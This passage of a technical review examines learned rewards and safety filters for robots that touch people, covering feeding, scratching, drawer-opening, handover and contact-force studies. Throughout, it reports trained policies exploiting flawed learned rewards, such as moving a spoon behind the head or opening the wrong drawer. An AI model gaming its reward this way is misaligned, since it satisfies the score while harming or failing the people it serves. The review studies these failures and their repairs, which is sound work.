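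The researchers used no human participants. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and then replaced some or all of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 runs of very uneven quality. They compared every run with every other, making $324\times323/2=52{,}326$ pairs, and used the true reward to pick the winner of each. From these choices, they trained a small neural network to learn a reward with the Bradley-Terry model. They tested its accuracy on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new runs. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each.

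| Comparisons used | Feeding: test accuracy | Feeding: success | Scratching: test accuracy | Scratching: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 86.9% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 1.3% |
| None (true reward) | – | 99.0% | – | 97.0% |

With the largest dataset, the feeding reward got only about 42 of the 1,770 test comparisons wrong, but the policy trained on it failed in two of five runs. The fault lay in the learned reward rather than in the training, which had found behaviour that the reward rated more highly than feeding the person. The learned reward gave its own policy an average score of 277 and the good policy 124, while their true scores were −27 and 129.

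More data helped a lot in feeding but hardly at all in scratching. A patient also couldn't realistically provide that much data, since 52,326 comparisons at ten seconds each would take one person about 145 hours. With 780 comparisons, which would take just over two hours, the success rate in feeding was 6%.

The labels in this test were also unusually good, because a formula produced them without mistakes. When Tien and colleagues simulated less reliable people, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got much worse. In one set of these runs, less than 3% of the labels were wrong.

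### How a spoon ends up behind the head

The feeding error comes down to a missing absolute value. Let $x$ be the spoon's position minus the mouth's position along a line from front to back, in centimetres, so that $x$ is negative in front of the face. A sensible reward for distance is $-|x|$, which is highest at the mouth. The network learned something closer to $x$ itself. In simplified form, the two compare as follows:

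| Spoon position | $x$ | Correct reward, $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Learned reward, $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 cm past the mouth, behind the head | 25 | −25 | 25 |

The two formulas are identical in front of the face, and most of the runs approached from there. No number of comparisons between such runs can show which formula is right. The formulas differ completely behind the head, where the learned one gives its best score to a spoon that has gone past the person.

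Tien and colleagues diagnosed this by making small changes to each input and measuring how the learned reward changed. The effect of front-to-back distance should have reversed at the mouth, but it stayed positive almost throughout, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved into the head and then behind it.

The scratching reward had the same fault. It also wrongly gave extra credit for movement commands to the last two of the arm's seven joints, because those commands happened to accompany good runs in the data. The resulting policy turned the last section of the arm in a circle while keeping the tool near the itch. The same reward had correctly ranked a different kind of flailing below real scratching.

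This happened even though the scratching network received the tool's current and previous positions and the force on the person. These inputs were enough to identify a proper scratch, but the network did not learn to combine the conditions. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. Giving a comfort model a force sensor therefore doesn't ensure that it learns how force affects comfort, even when force affected the preferences it was trained on.

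Missing inputs cause a different failure. In a separate feeding comparison, the robot succeeded 97% of the time with a reward model that had all the relevant inputs, which shows that a learned feeding reward can work. With a model that could not observe the food, it succeeded 4% of the time, because it brought the spoon close to the mouth without keeping the food on it. Tien and colleagues found that larger reward networks helped in feeding when the dataset was large, which may explain why the model with all the relevant inputs did so much better than the earlier feeding model.

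### Maximisation moves the robot away from the data

As in the earlier example with invented forces, maximising the learned reward took these robots beyond the training data, where a held-out test could not expose the reward's errors. Tien and colleagues measured these errors with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two rewards are equivalent. In one test, they compared a small and a larger reward network. The larger network was closer to the true reward on states from the training data (0.21 versus 0.23) but further from it on states that came up during policy training (0.71 versus 0.60).

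These failures fit a general result that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. If a robot's possible policies vary continuously, and neither the true nor the learned reward rates all policies equally, then the two rewards either rank all policies identically or rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The 2026 paper extends this to robots that plan with an imperfect learned model of how the world moves. The theorem doesn't show that the disagreement is large or that training will find it, though both were true in feeding and scratching.

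Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for entering states far from the training data, much as developers of language models keep a new policy close to an older one. A second network estimated how far each state was from the data. Performance became even worse, because the policy also exploited errors in the penalty. Tien and colleagues still think a better version of the idea might work.

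Removing irrelevant inputs worked well for a third task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. It did not fix feeding, because the input with the wrong weight was the distance to the mouth, which the robot needs. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people give a reason for each choice, such as that the robot picked up the large box, and the learned rewards rely much less on irrelevant features. A reason like "it scratched the itch" might have reduced the credit for joint movement. "The spoon got closer to the mouth" would probably not have corrected the sign error, because when the spoon is in front of the face, that reason fits both formulas equally well.

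The most direct correction is to collect comparisons on the new policy's behaviour. Someone who sees a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head will choose the first, and that choice contradicts the learned reward. Tien and colleagues recommend repeating comparisons in this way but ran only preliminary tests of it. The method also depends on what the judge can perceive. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which people compared video clips of a robot claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to hold the object, and the researchers had to add visual depth cues. A person who judges a massage from video has a similar problem, because pressure on the skin may be hard to see.

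### Newer reward models on a physical arm

By 2026, many researchers had replaced small, task-specific reward networks with large models that score camera images against a written instruction. These models are trained on far more data, but their rewards can still be wrong. In a simulated assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training although the robot never completed the task, because the model kept predicting success too early.

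Anyone watching the robot would notice that failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one that is easier to miss. They trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight images of a run. The drawer above was already partly open. A run counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled that drawer further open and did not open the middle one.

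Training with Robometer's reward raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but also raised wrong-object failures by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers instead rewarded how far the correct drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, produced the same pattern as Robometer.

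Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because in most failures the robot achieved very little, and Robometer scored those runs low.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If all runs with the same outcome $c$ received the same score $r_c$, the formula would reduce to

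$$p_{\text{new}}(c)\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}(c)\,e^{\,r_c/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and the remaining failures about 0.18. With $\beta=0.5$, a value that gives changes of roughly the measured size, successes rise from 17% to 30% of runs and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. Both take the place of runs that achieved little. If wrong-object failures had scored 0.18 like the others, their share would have fallen to 11%.

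A bad behaviour can become more common without outscoring a good one, as long as it scores above the average of the runs it can replace. Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter most, and the result can be worse. In a restricted version of the drawer task, one training run reduced successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54.

The researchers then ran the policies from simulation on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% of trials before reward training to 24.2% after training with Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. Policies trained on the correct drawer's movement opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 20.0%.

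These experiments used drawers and cubes, and the robot did not touch anyone. They show that the problem can carry over from simulation to a real robot arm, but not how often it would occur in care. A comparable error in care might be a robot washing the wrong arm while the reward model scores its movements highly.

### A check before training, and a repair

Luo and colleagues also use this explanation as the basis for a check before any reward training. They let the initial policy perform the task, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the runs with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. It needs 120 to 512 runs, while training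 once uses 5,040.

A care robot's designer could use the same procedure with a label such as "pressed too hard" or "touched the wrong place". But it only covers failures that the designer has thought of and that the initial policy already produces. It would probably have missed a spoon behind the head, because the spoon almost never went there in the early runs, which would have supplied few or no scores to average.

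When the check predicts a problem, Luo and colleagues change the reward. After each simulated run, they return every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-render the images and score them with Robometer. A run that opened the wrong drawer now looks as if the robot had moved nothing, and the average score for wrong-object failures falls from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the correct drawer's movement. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% under the original reward.

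The repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator during training and only applies when the robot's error is moving the wrong thing. A drawer moved by mistake has an original position to return to, but a wipe that lands on the correct arm and hurts has no equivalent, so this method would not correct a reward that had misjudged comfort.

### When the reward pays for contact force

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a case in which high contact force is itself the exploit, whereas in the earlier examples it was at most a side effect of the robot's mistake. Their simulated four-legged robot normally earns reward for walking forward and loses some for contact force. They added a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever that force exceeded 400 and the robot moved faster than 3.5, in the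 simulator's units. Any step above both thresholds therefore earns a bonus of more than 4,000. The bonus imitates a sensor fault in which hard footfalls make a robot appear to be moving faster than it is.

An ordinary learner pursued the bonus and walked worse than one that never received it. The researchers' method, MCVL, checks new experiences whose reward differs from a learned model's prediction. It trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower by the method's current estimate. With MCVL, the robot performed about as well as one trained on the intended reward, but training took three times as long. The method also needs initial data that contains no examples of the exploit.

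The bonus was artificial, and the robot's feet struck the ground rather than a person. A comparison run gives more direct evidence about learned rewards. Opryshko and colleagues trained a reward model on random movements, froze it and let the policy maximise its predictions. This worked well in five of seven tasks, including the four-legged robot when averaged over its ten runs. In one of those runs, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and the predicted reward rose far above anything achievable while real performance collapsed.

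Hand-written rewards can also lead to excessive force. In *ContactRL* (2025), a policy rewarded only for reaching exceeded 50 N in 52% of runs.

### Which of these failures a force limit would prevent

A hard limit on force helps against a misidentified reward only when the resulting behaviour involves too much force.

| Behaviour | Would a force limit prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Driving the spoon hard into the face | Yes, above the limit |
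| Moving the spoon behind the head without touching it | No |
| Holding an empty spoon at the mouth | No |
| Swinging the arm in circles beside the itch | Only blows above the limit |
| Gently washing the wrong arm | No |
| Stamping to earn the force bonus | Yes, if the limit is below 400 |

For the four-legged robot, a limit below 400 would make the bonus unattainable and remove the incentive. The limit would have to rely on a force measurement that the sensor fault does not affect, because if the reward and the limit share a faulty sensor, both can fail at the same time.

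The feeding robot is a harder case. Suppose a filter caps the force on the face at 65 N, the ISO value for factory robots, and the person's head blocks the spoon's path. The signed-distance reward still rises with every millimetre the spoon moves backwards, so the reward favours continuing to press the spoon against the face, up to 65 N. Only a strong enough learned penalty on force would keep the force below that limit. The filter turns a potentially dangerous blow into steady pressure that the person would very likely find unpleasant. If the robot finds a way around the head, the force limit has no effect.

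A boundary that keeps the spoon in front of the face would stop the robot from going behind the head, but someone has to foresee the need for each boundary. Tien and colleagues found the sign error by watching the trained policy and examining its reward, after a test with 97.6% accuracy had not revealed it. The trained behaviour of a robot that touches people therefore needs its own test, in simulation or on a dummy, that measures contact force and task success separately from the learned reward.

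### Accidents outside the laboratory

A brief search of news reports and research papers found no injury or near miss during human-robot contact that anyone had attributed to a learned reward. The search did not cover accident investigations or workplace injury records, so it may have missed some cases. Because few robots with learned comfort rewards touch people outside research projects, the lack of known accidents is weak evidence that such rewards are safe.

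Three robot accidents that reached the news had reported causes other than a reward learned from human preferences. In *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, describes a humanoid robot that moved abruptly at a visitor who had held out a hand, and attributes this to a programming or sensor error. In its entry *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), the robot was copying a person's movements. In *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), a dancing robot hugged a student after signal interference, without injuring her.

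## Taking small objects from a hand: a force reward and an energy limit

The feeding, scratching and drawer-opening robots failed because a model had learned the wrong reward from data. *ContactRL*, by Sundas Mulkana and three colleagues at the University of Glasgow, uses a hand-written reward. That reward isn't based on anyone's comfort preferences, so the paper shows how weights and limits interact without the added problem of a misjudged preference.

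A small robot arm, the UR3e, has to pick a screw or another small object out of a person's upturned palm. The gripper can hardly avoid touching the palm, so the researchers couldn't follow most safe motion planners in treating every contact as a failure. They wanted the arm to finish quickly and touch the hand lightly.

They trained the policy in a physics simulator with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards some randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. The policy receives nine numbers (the gripper's position, the hand's position and the gripper's velocity, each in three dimensions) and chooses the gripper's next small step. The listed inputs don't include force, although the researchers later mention force feedback channels. If that list is correct, the policy can learn to approach the hand slowly, but it cannot measure the contact force and ease off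 in response.

### The reward and the 50 N threshold

The reward is a weighted sum of four terms. The reach term subtracts the distance to the hand and pays 500 points on contact. The jerk term discourages sudden changes from one step to the next. The proximity term pays for large steps in proportion to the distance still to cover, so haste near the hand earns almost nothing. The force term is zero without contact and otherwise

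$$r_{\text{force}}(F)=\begin{cases}50\,(1-F/50) & \text{if } F\le 50\\[2pt] -50\,(F-50)/50 & \text{if } F>50,\end{cases}$$

where $F$ is the force on the palm in newtons.

Both the bonus for gentle contact and the penalty for hard contact simplify to $50-F$, so an extra newton lowers the reward by the same amount at 5 N as at 200 N. The force term has a weight of 2 in the final reward, so lowering the threshold from 50 N to 20 N would take 60 points off every contact without changing the gain from touching more gently.

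With that weight, and ignoring the two smaller terms, a contact scores $500+2(50-F)=600-2F$ points, which is 580 at 10 N, 500 at 50 N and 400 at 100 N. A robot that hovers beside the hand scores about zero, so touching the hand scores higher at any force below 300 N.

In the invented example at the start, a penalty on every newton led to either maximum force or no contact. The penalty works better here because the robot collects all 500 points at once, even for the lightest touch. The robot still has an incentive to make hard contact, because it loses points for every step spent away from the hand and so gains by arriving fast.

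The researchers describe 50 N both as the force above which people feel discomfort and as the safe limit for human contact, though a comfort threshold and a hard limit are usually far apart. For the safe limit they cite *Modeling contact forces during human-robot interactions for performing activities of daily living* (2023), which studied hair brushing, face wiping and shaving tools that touch the head and face rather than the palm.

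50 N is a cautious limit on pain. ISO allows 140 N on a clamped hand and 280 N on a free one, and the curve that Behrens and colleagues fitted for slow pinching on the back of the hand implies that 50 N hurts about 6% of people. Little evidence supports 50 N as a comfort threshold, because the Glasgow researchers did not ask anyone which forces felt comfortable.

### What each term changed

The researchers trained the policy with five sets of weights and tested each over 1,000 simulated runs.

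| Weights: reach, force, jerk, proximity | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | Force above 50 N in 52% of runs |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Above 50 N in 13% of runs, with no loss of speed |
| 1, 2, 0, 0 | Overly cautious movement |
| 1, 2, 1, 0 | Steadier speed, but still an abrupt approach |
| 1, 2, 1, 1 | Above 50 N in 0.2% of runs, median peak force below 10 N |

Without a force term in its reward, the robot hit the hand harder than necessary. Adding the term removed most of the excess force without reducing task performance. Doubling the term's weight then made the robot too cautious. The researchers got the best result after adding reward terms for the approach itself.

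A likely reason is that the force term applies only on contact, at the end of a run, so it gives the learner little information about which earlier steps were too fast, while the proximity term applies at every step. However, the last set of weights differs from the second in three places, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.2% is due to proximity alone.

The simulated forces also depend on how stiff the hand is. The researchers modelled the hand as a 0.5 kg flat plate and named mass and friction as the properties that determine the force. They give no value for stiffness, although the peak force in ISO's collision model grows with the square root of stiffness. A stiffer simulated hand could have produced different violation rates with the same policy.

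Penalty weights that work in one setting can fail badly in a similar one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the robot left the safe area, while with a weight of 5 it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

### Two methods with an explicit constraint

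The Glasgow researchers compared their weighted reward with two forms of constrained reinforcement learning. The first was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed as an alternative to fixed penalties. It enforces the bound afresh at every update:

1. It runs the current policy and estimates how small changes would affect the average reward and the average cost.
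2. Among policies close to the current one, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the bound.
3. It checks the choice against the sampled data and shortens the step if the estimates break the bound.
4. If no nearby policy meets the bound, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

The predictions can be wrong, so the guarantee is approximate. Achiam and colleagues prove that the average cost $J_C$ after an update satisfies

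$$J_C \le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $d$ is the bound, $\delta$ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value used for the handover robot, and $\delta=0.01$, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. That is too loose to protect anyone. In their own simulations the method did far better than the theorem requires and held the average cost almost exactly at the bound.

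The second method, SAC-Lagrangian, adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violations. The penalty builds up from past errors, so it reacts late. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, this delay makes training swing between violations and excessive caution.

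Starting with a high penalty weight avoids the early violations, but when Achiam and colleagues tried this with a related method, it could greatly reduce reward. Other researchers make the weight also respond to the current error and its trend. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a way to estimate disturbances and compensate for them, and reports less oscillation in simulation.

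In the simulated handover, *ContactRL* reports these results:

| Method | Success | Time | Force, mean ± spread | Violations | Stated violation rate | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | 87.2% | 0.50 s | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 1 | 0.20% | 931 |
| CPO | 33.3% | 0.35 s | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 7 | 2.41% | 1,355 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 1.08 s | 14.8 ± 29.6 N | 1 | 0.20% | 3,924 |

CPO has the lowest average force and the most violations. Force can't be negative, so a spread of 44 N around a mean of 6 N requires a few very hard contacts. For example, the mean and spread would be about the same if 1.9% of runs reached 324 N and the rest had no force. This policy would easily have satisfied a 50 N bound on average force.

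The researchers don't state which cost function or bound they gave the two constrained methods, so the table can't show whether the methods failed or met a poorly chosen constraint. They also don't report tuning these methods, although they tried five sets of weights for their own reward. I think the table is evidence that a well-tuned weighted reward can work on this task, but not that it beats constraints in general.

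The safety figures are also less precise than they look. One violation in 1,000 runs is 0.1%, not 0.2%, and seven would be 0.7%, not 2.41%. Even one violation in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%. The weighted reward had no fewer violations than SAC-Lagrangian, but it completed far more handovers, in half the time and with smoother movement.

### The energy filter

A reward cannot rule out the remaining hard contacts, so the researchers put a safety filter between the trained policy and the arm. It limits the gripper's kinetic energy. Every 4 milliseconds it does the following:

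1. It converts the policy's chosen step into a velocity.
2. It smooths this velocity to remove shaking, by mixing 53% of the previous smoothed value with 47% of the new command.
3. It compares the resulting speed with the highest speed that the energy limit allows.
4. It passes a slower command unchanged and scales a faster one down to that speed, keeping its direction.

The researchers set the limit at 0.30 joules, a value that they chose empirically, and took the moving mass to be 0.93 kg. The highest speed is therefore

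$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2E_{\max}}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.30}{0.93}}\approx0.80\ \text{m/s}.$$

A command of 1.2 m/s, for example, becomes 0.80 m/s in the same direction.

They derive this rule from a control barrier function, $h=0.30-\tfrac12(0.93)v^2$. Because the mass and the limit are fixed, the rule is a speed cap that is the same everywhere. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (Singletary, Kolathaya and Ames, 2020) introduced a more flexible energy-based barrier function for avoiding obstacles. It combines kinetic energy with a measure of how far the arm is from danger, so the permitted energy shrinks as the arm gets closer.

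In simulations that randomly varied the policy's actions, the unfiltered arm shook slightly and sometimes sped up suddenly near the end. Smoothing alone reduced the shaking but could still let through commands above the energy limit. With the speed cap added, the arm slowed steadily as it approached the hand.

The filter needs no retraining, but the policy never learns to work with it. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) combine safe reinforcement learning with energy-based control during both training and use. They are concerned that a policy can become unstable in contact if the controller keeps adding energy. Zanella and colleagues describe another way to train within an energy limit, in which the controller draws on a virtual tank of energy and can't add more than the tank contains.

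### 360 handovers

Twelve healthy people then let the filtered robot take five kinds of object from their palms, three times in each of two positions, for a total of 360 handovers. *ContactRL* reports that the measured force stayed below 10 N in every handover, below 7 N in 95% of them, and below 3 N in most. Cylinders and screws led to more force than cubes, and the position that brought the gripper closer led to more force than the other. The statistical analysis of these differences has the degrees of freedom for eight participants, not twelve, and the researchers don't explain why.

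The force sensor was in the robot's wrist, behind the gripper, so it did not measure the part of an impact that only slowed the gripper. It took a reading every 4 milliseconds. ISO's model predicts that an impact on a free hand lasts about 7 milliseconds, so the highest reading could be almost 40% below the true peak. The measurements are therefore better evidence about steady pressure than about the first instant of contact.

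If the readings are roughly right, they provide little evidence about the filter. In ISO's model, a force of 10 N on a free hand corresponds to a gripper speed of about 0.06 m/s. The cap was 0.80 m/s, so the filter probably did not intervene at the moment of contact. The forces were low because the policy approached gently, and perhaps also because the researchers had told participants to be careful. Testing the filter would require a policy that commands the gripper to hit the hand fast, with a dummy in place of the person.

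The robot was gentle but inaccurate. In 30 separate reaching trials, the average error was 1.7 cm, 2.7 cm and 4.2 cm along the three axes, and only half of the reaches ended within 1 cm of the target. These errors are large for a robot picking up screws, and some participants moved slightly to help it complete the task. The researchers attribute the errors partly to differences between the simulator and the real arm, and partly to the filter, which they think suppressed small corrections near the target. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the filter, because small corrections are slow and the energy limit passes slow commands unchanged. They didn't report accuracy without the filter, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

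### Does 0.30 joules keep the force below 50 N?

The researchers state that the filter guarantees a force below 50 N. They argue that force is the rate at which momentum changes, so a limit on energy also limits force. But that rate also depends on how quickly the mass stops. At the energy limit, the 0.93 kg mass has a momentum of 0.75 kg·m/s. Stopping it in 15 milliseconds takes an average force of 50 N, and stopping it in 5 milliseconds takes 150 N. The stopping time depends on the stiffness of the hand, which the filter does not account for.

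ISO's collision model includes it. With ISO's values for the hand, 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg, the reduced mass for a free hand is 0.365 kg, and the formula from the ISO section gives

$$F=v\sqrt{\mu k}=0.80\sqrt{0.365\times75{,}000}\approx133\ \text{N}.$$

If the hand is resting on a table and can't move, all the energy goes into compressing it:

$$F=\sqrt{2Ek}=\sqrt{2\times0.30\times75{,}000}\approx212\ \text{N}.$$

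These are calculations, not measurements, and tests by Kirschner and colleagues showed how rough the model is for a clamped hand. But the main conclusion, that the energy limit alone does not keep the force within 50 N, doesn't depend on precise inputs. For 0.30 joules to produce no more than 50 N, a free hand would have to be seven times softer than ISO assumes, and a clamped hand eighteen times softer.

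The robot may meet the force limits in ISO's factory standard while exceeding the limit its own designers set. Both results are below the 280 N that ISO allows for a short impact, although 212 N is above the 140 N it allows for sustained clamping.

The mass is a further problem, because a single figure can't be right for every posture and direction. Kirschner and colleagues give values from 2.9 to 11.35 kg for four other arms. The UR3e isn't among them and is a small arm, but 0.93 kg is less than a third of the lowest value and probably too low. The filter would allow 0.80 m/s whatever the true mass is:

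| True effective mass | Energy at 0.80 m/s | Force, free hand | Force, clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg | 0.30 J | 133 N | 212 N |
| 2 kg | 0.65 J | 149 N | 311 N |
| 3 kg | 0.97 J | 156 N | 381 N |

An error in the mass matters much more for a clamped hand than for a free one, where it has little effect. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (Califano, Logmans and Roozing, 2024) avoids the fixed mass with a filter that calculates the energy of the whole arm from its current posture and the speed of every joint. The paper tests the filter on a physical Franka arm and proves that it only ever takes energy out of the arm, so it can't destabilise a controller that was stable without it.

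Even this version can exceed its limit when someone pushes the arm and the filter doesn't measure the push. If the energy settles at a constant level, the excess is

$$E-E_{\max}=\frac{P_{\text{ext}}}{\gamma},$$

where $P_{\text{ext}}$ is the power that the person supplies and $\gamma$ here sets how strongly the filter reacts. A person who pulls the arm along with 5 N at 0.8 m/s supplies 4 watts. With $\gamma$ at 20 per second, the energy would settle 0.2 joules above the limit. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the excess, but the filter then intervenes later and more abruptly in normal use.

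Like ISO's speed limits, a limit on kinetic energy doesn't cover steady pressing. Zanella and colleagues note that an arm within its energy limit can still release that energy suddenly, so a designer should limit power too. For the handover robot, a stop triggered by the wrist sensor could limit sustained force, but it would react too late for the first impact.

A speed limit consistent with 50 N would be much lower. With the mass the researchers used, the model gives 0.30 m/s for a free hand and 0.19 m/s for a clamped one. These speeds correspond to 0.042 and 0.017 joules, a seventh and an eighteenth of the energy limit they used. If the true mass is 3 kg, the speed limit for a clamped hand falls to 0.11 m/s.

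The robot needs to move at these speeds only near the hand, though using them everywhere would make it slow. Covering the last 5 cm at 0.19 m/s instead of 0.80 m/s adds about 0.2 seconds, and at 0.11 m/s about 0.4 seconds. The filter would then need the hand's position and would have to brake the robot before it reaches the hand. Filters based on reachable sets calculate this explicitly.

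## Formally verified limits with user preferences inside them

The energy filter for handovers caps the robot's speed everywhere because it doesn't use the hand's position. Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and their colleagues at the Technical University of Munich build filters that track the whole person and slow the robot only where contact is possible. They prove that the robot stays within its contact limit under certain assumptions. In one of their systems, a person's spoken preferences influence which motion the robot chooses, and the filter then checks that motion like any other.

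### How the filter checks a motion

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put their filter between a learned policy and a simulated robot arm. The policy proposes a new target for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The filter runs every 4 milliseconds and does the following:

1. It plans the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the target.
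2. It adds a fail-safe stop, in which the arm brakes hard to a standstill without leaving its planned path.
3. It calculates every place that each part of the person's body could reach before the arm has stopped, assuming that no part moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. It calculates the space that the arm will sweep through in the same period.
5. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm carries out the planned 4 milliseconds. If they do, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

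Engineers call steps 3 and 4 reachability analysis. The proof of safety is by induction and doesn't depend on what the policy proposes. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. After that, it makes a new movement only if a verified stop follows, so it can always stop before anyone can touch the moving arm.

The guarantee is that the arm has stopped by the time any contact happens. It cannot rule out contact altogether, because a person can always walk into a stationary arm.

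The faster the arm moves, the more distance it must keep from a person, because it takes longer to stop. With the limits used in the simulation, a joint at top speed takes about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in that time. If the filter checked each target only once, it would have to look ahead another 200 milliseconds and keep about 40 cm more distance. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, give this extra distance as the reason for checking repeatedly while the arm moves towards a target.

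### Stopping before contact or slowing down for it

A robot that always stops before contact can't do much for someone who needs to be touched. *Human-Robot Gym*, a set of eight simulated tasks, therefore has two safety modes. Six tasks use the stopping mode, and the two handover tasks use a mode in which the robot slows to 5 mm/s before any possible contact and otherwise moves at full speed.

At 5 mm/s, each centimetre takes 2 seconds. The group's later handover system, *Text2Interaction*, allows much faster contact on a physical arm, with one speed each for beginners, intermediate users and experts. ISO's collision model gives a rough idea of the resulting forces for the 4 kg example robot:

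| Setting | Contact speed | Peak force, free hand | Peak force, clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-Robot Gym* | 0.005 m/s | 1 N | 3 N |
| Beginner | 0.05 m/s | 10 N | 27 N |
| Intermediate | 0.15 m/s | 30 N | 82 N |
| Expert | 0.20 m/s | 40 N | 110 N |

All of these forces are within ISO's limits for the hand. Someone with the 35 N comfort threshold from the earlier example would accept the beginner setting in both situations, the intermediate setting only when the hand is free to move, and the expert setting in neither. These speeds don't limit the force of sustained contact, so the later system has a third, compliant mode in which the arm yields to keep the force between its gripper and the person low.

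### From a spoken preference to a score

Thumm, Agia and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Interaction*, combined the filter with preferences that users state in their own words. A user might ask for a screwdriver with the handle pointing towards them. A large language model, in this case a version of GPT-4, turns the request into three things:

- a sequence of basic skills, such as picking up the screwdriver and handing it over
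- a short Python function for each skill, which scores how well a motion fits the request, from 0 to 1
- a setting for the safety controller, chosen from a fixed menu

The researchers gave the language model ready-made functions to build the scoring functions from. Some measure positions and angles, and others convert a measurement into a score. For the instruction to place an object to the left of a blue box, one function gives 0 if the object is not to the left at all and 1 if it is at least 10 cm to the left. The score rises linearly in between, so a position 4 cm to the left scores 0.4.

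None of the building blocks measures force or pressure, so a request for a gentler touch can change only the robot's speed, posture or controller setting.

The system treats each score as the probability that the user will like the motion. A separate set of networks, trained beforehand, estimates the probability that each skill will succeed. The planner then looks for the sequence of motions that maximises the product of all these probabilities. For a plan with $n$ skills, this is

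$$(p_1 \times c_1)\times(p_2 \times c_2)\times\dots\times(p_n \times c_n),$$

where $p_k$ is the preference score of the motion chosen for skill $k$ and $c_k$ is its chance of success. If every plan scores zero, the system plans one skill at a time instead.

Many earlier systems added preference and success together. The following invented numbers show how the choice of formula can change the plan:

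| Way of handing over the screwdriver | Chance of success | Preference score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure grip, tip towards the user | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| Grip at the very tip, handle towards the user | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| Grip on the rod, handle mostly towards the user | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.39 |

A planner that ranks options only by success picks the first one. Adding the two values ranks the second option highest, even though it usually fails, and multiplying them ranks the third highest. The product works better here because the user needs a handover that is both successful and comfortable.

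Thumm and colleagues tested the scoring functions on 15 simulated tasks of arranging objects. For each task they tried three sets of worked examples in the language model's prompt, and all 45 attempts produced functions that ran. Planning with the product succeeded about as often as the alternatives or more often, and its plans scored much higher on preference. However, they measured preference with functions they had written by hand, not by asking people. The system had the most trouble with vague requests, such as placing something as far left as possible.

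### Why the filter stays outside the score

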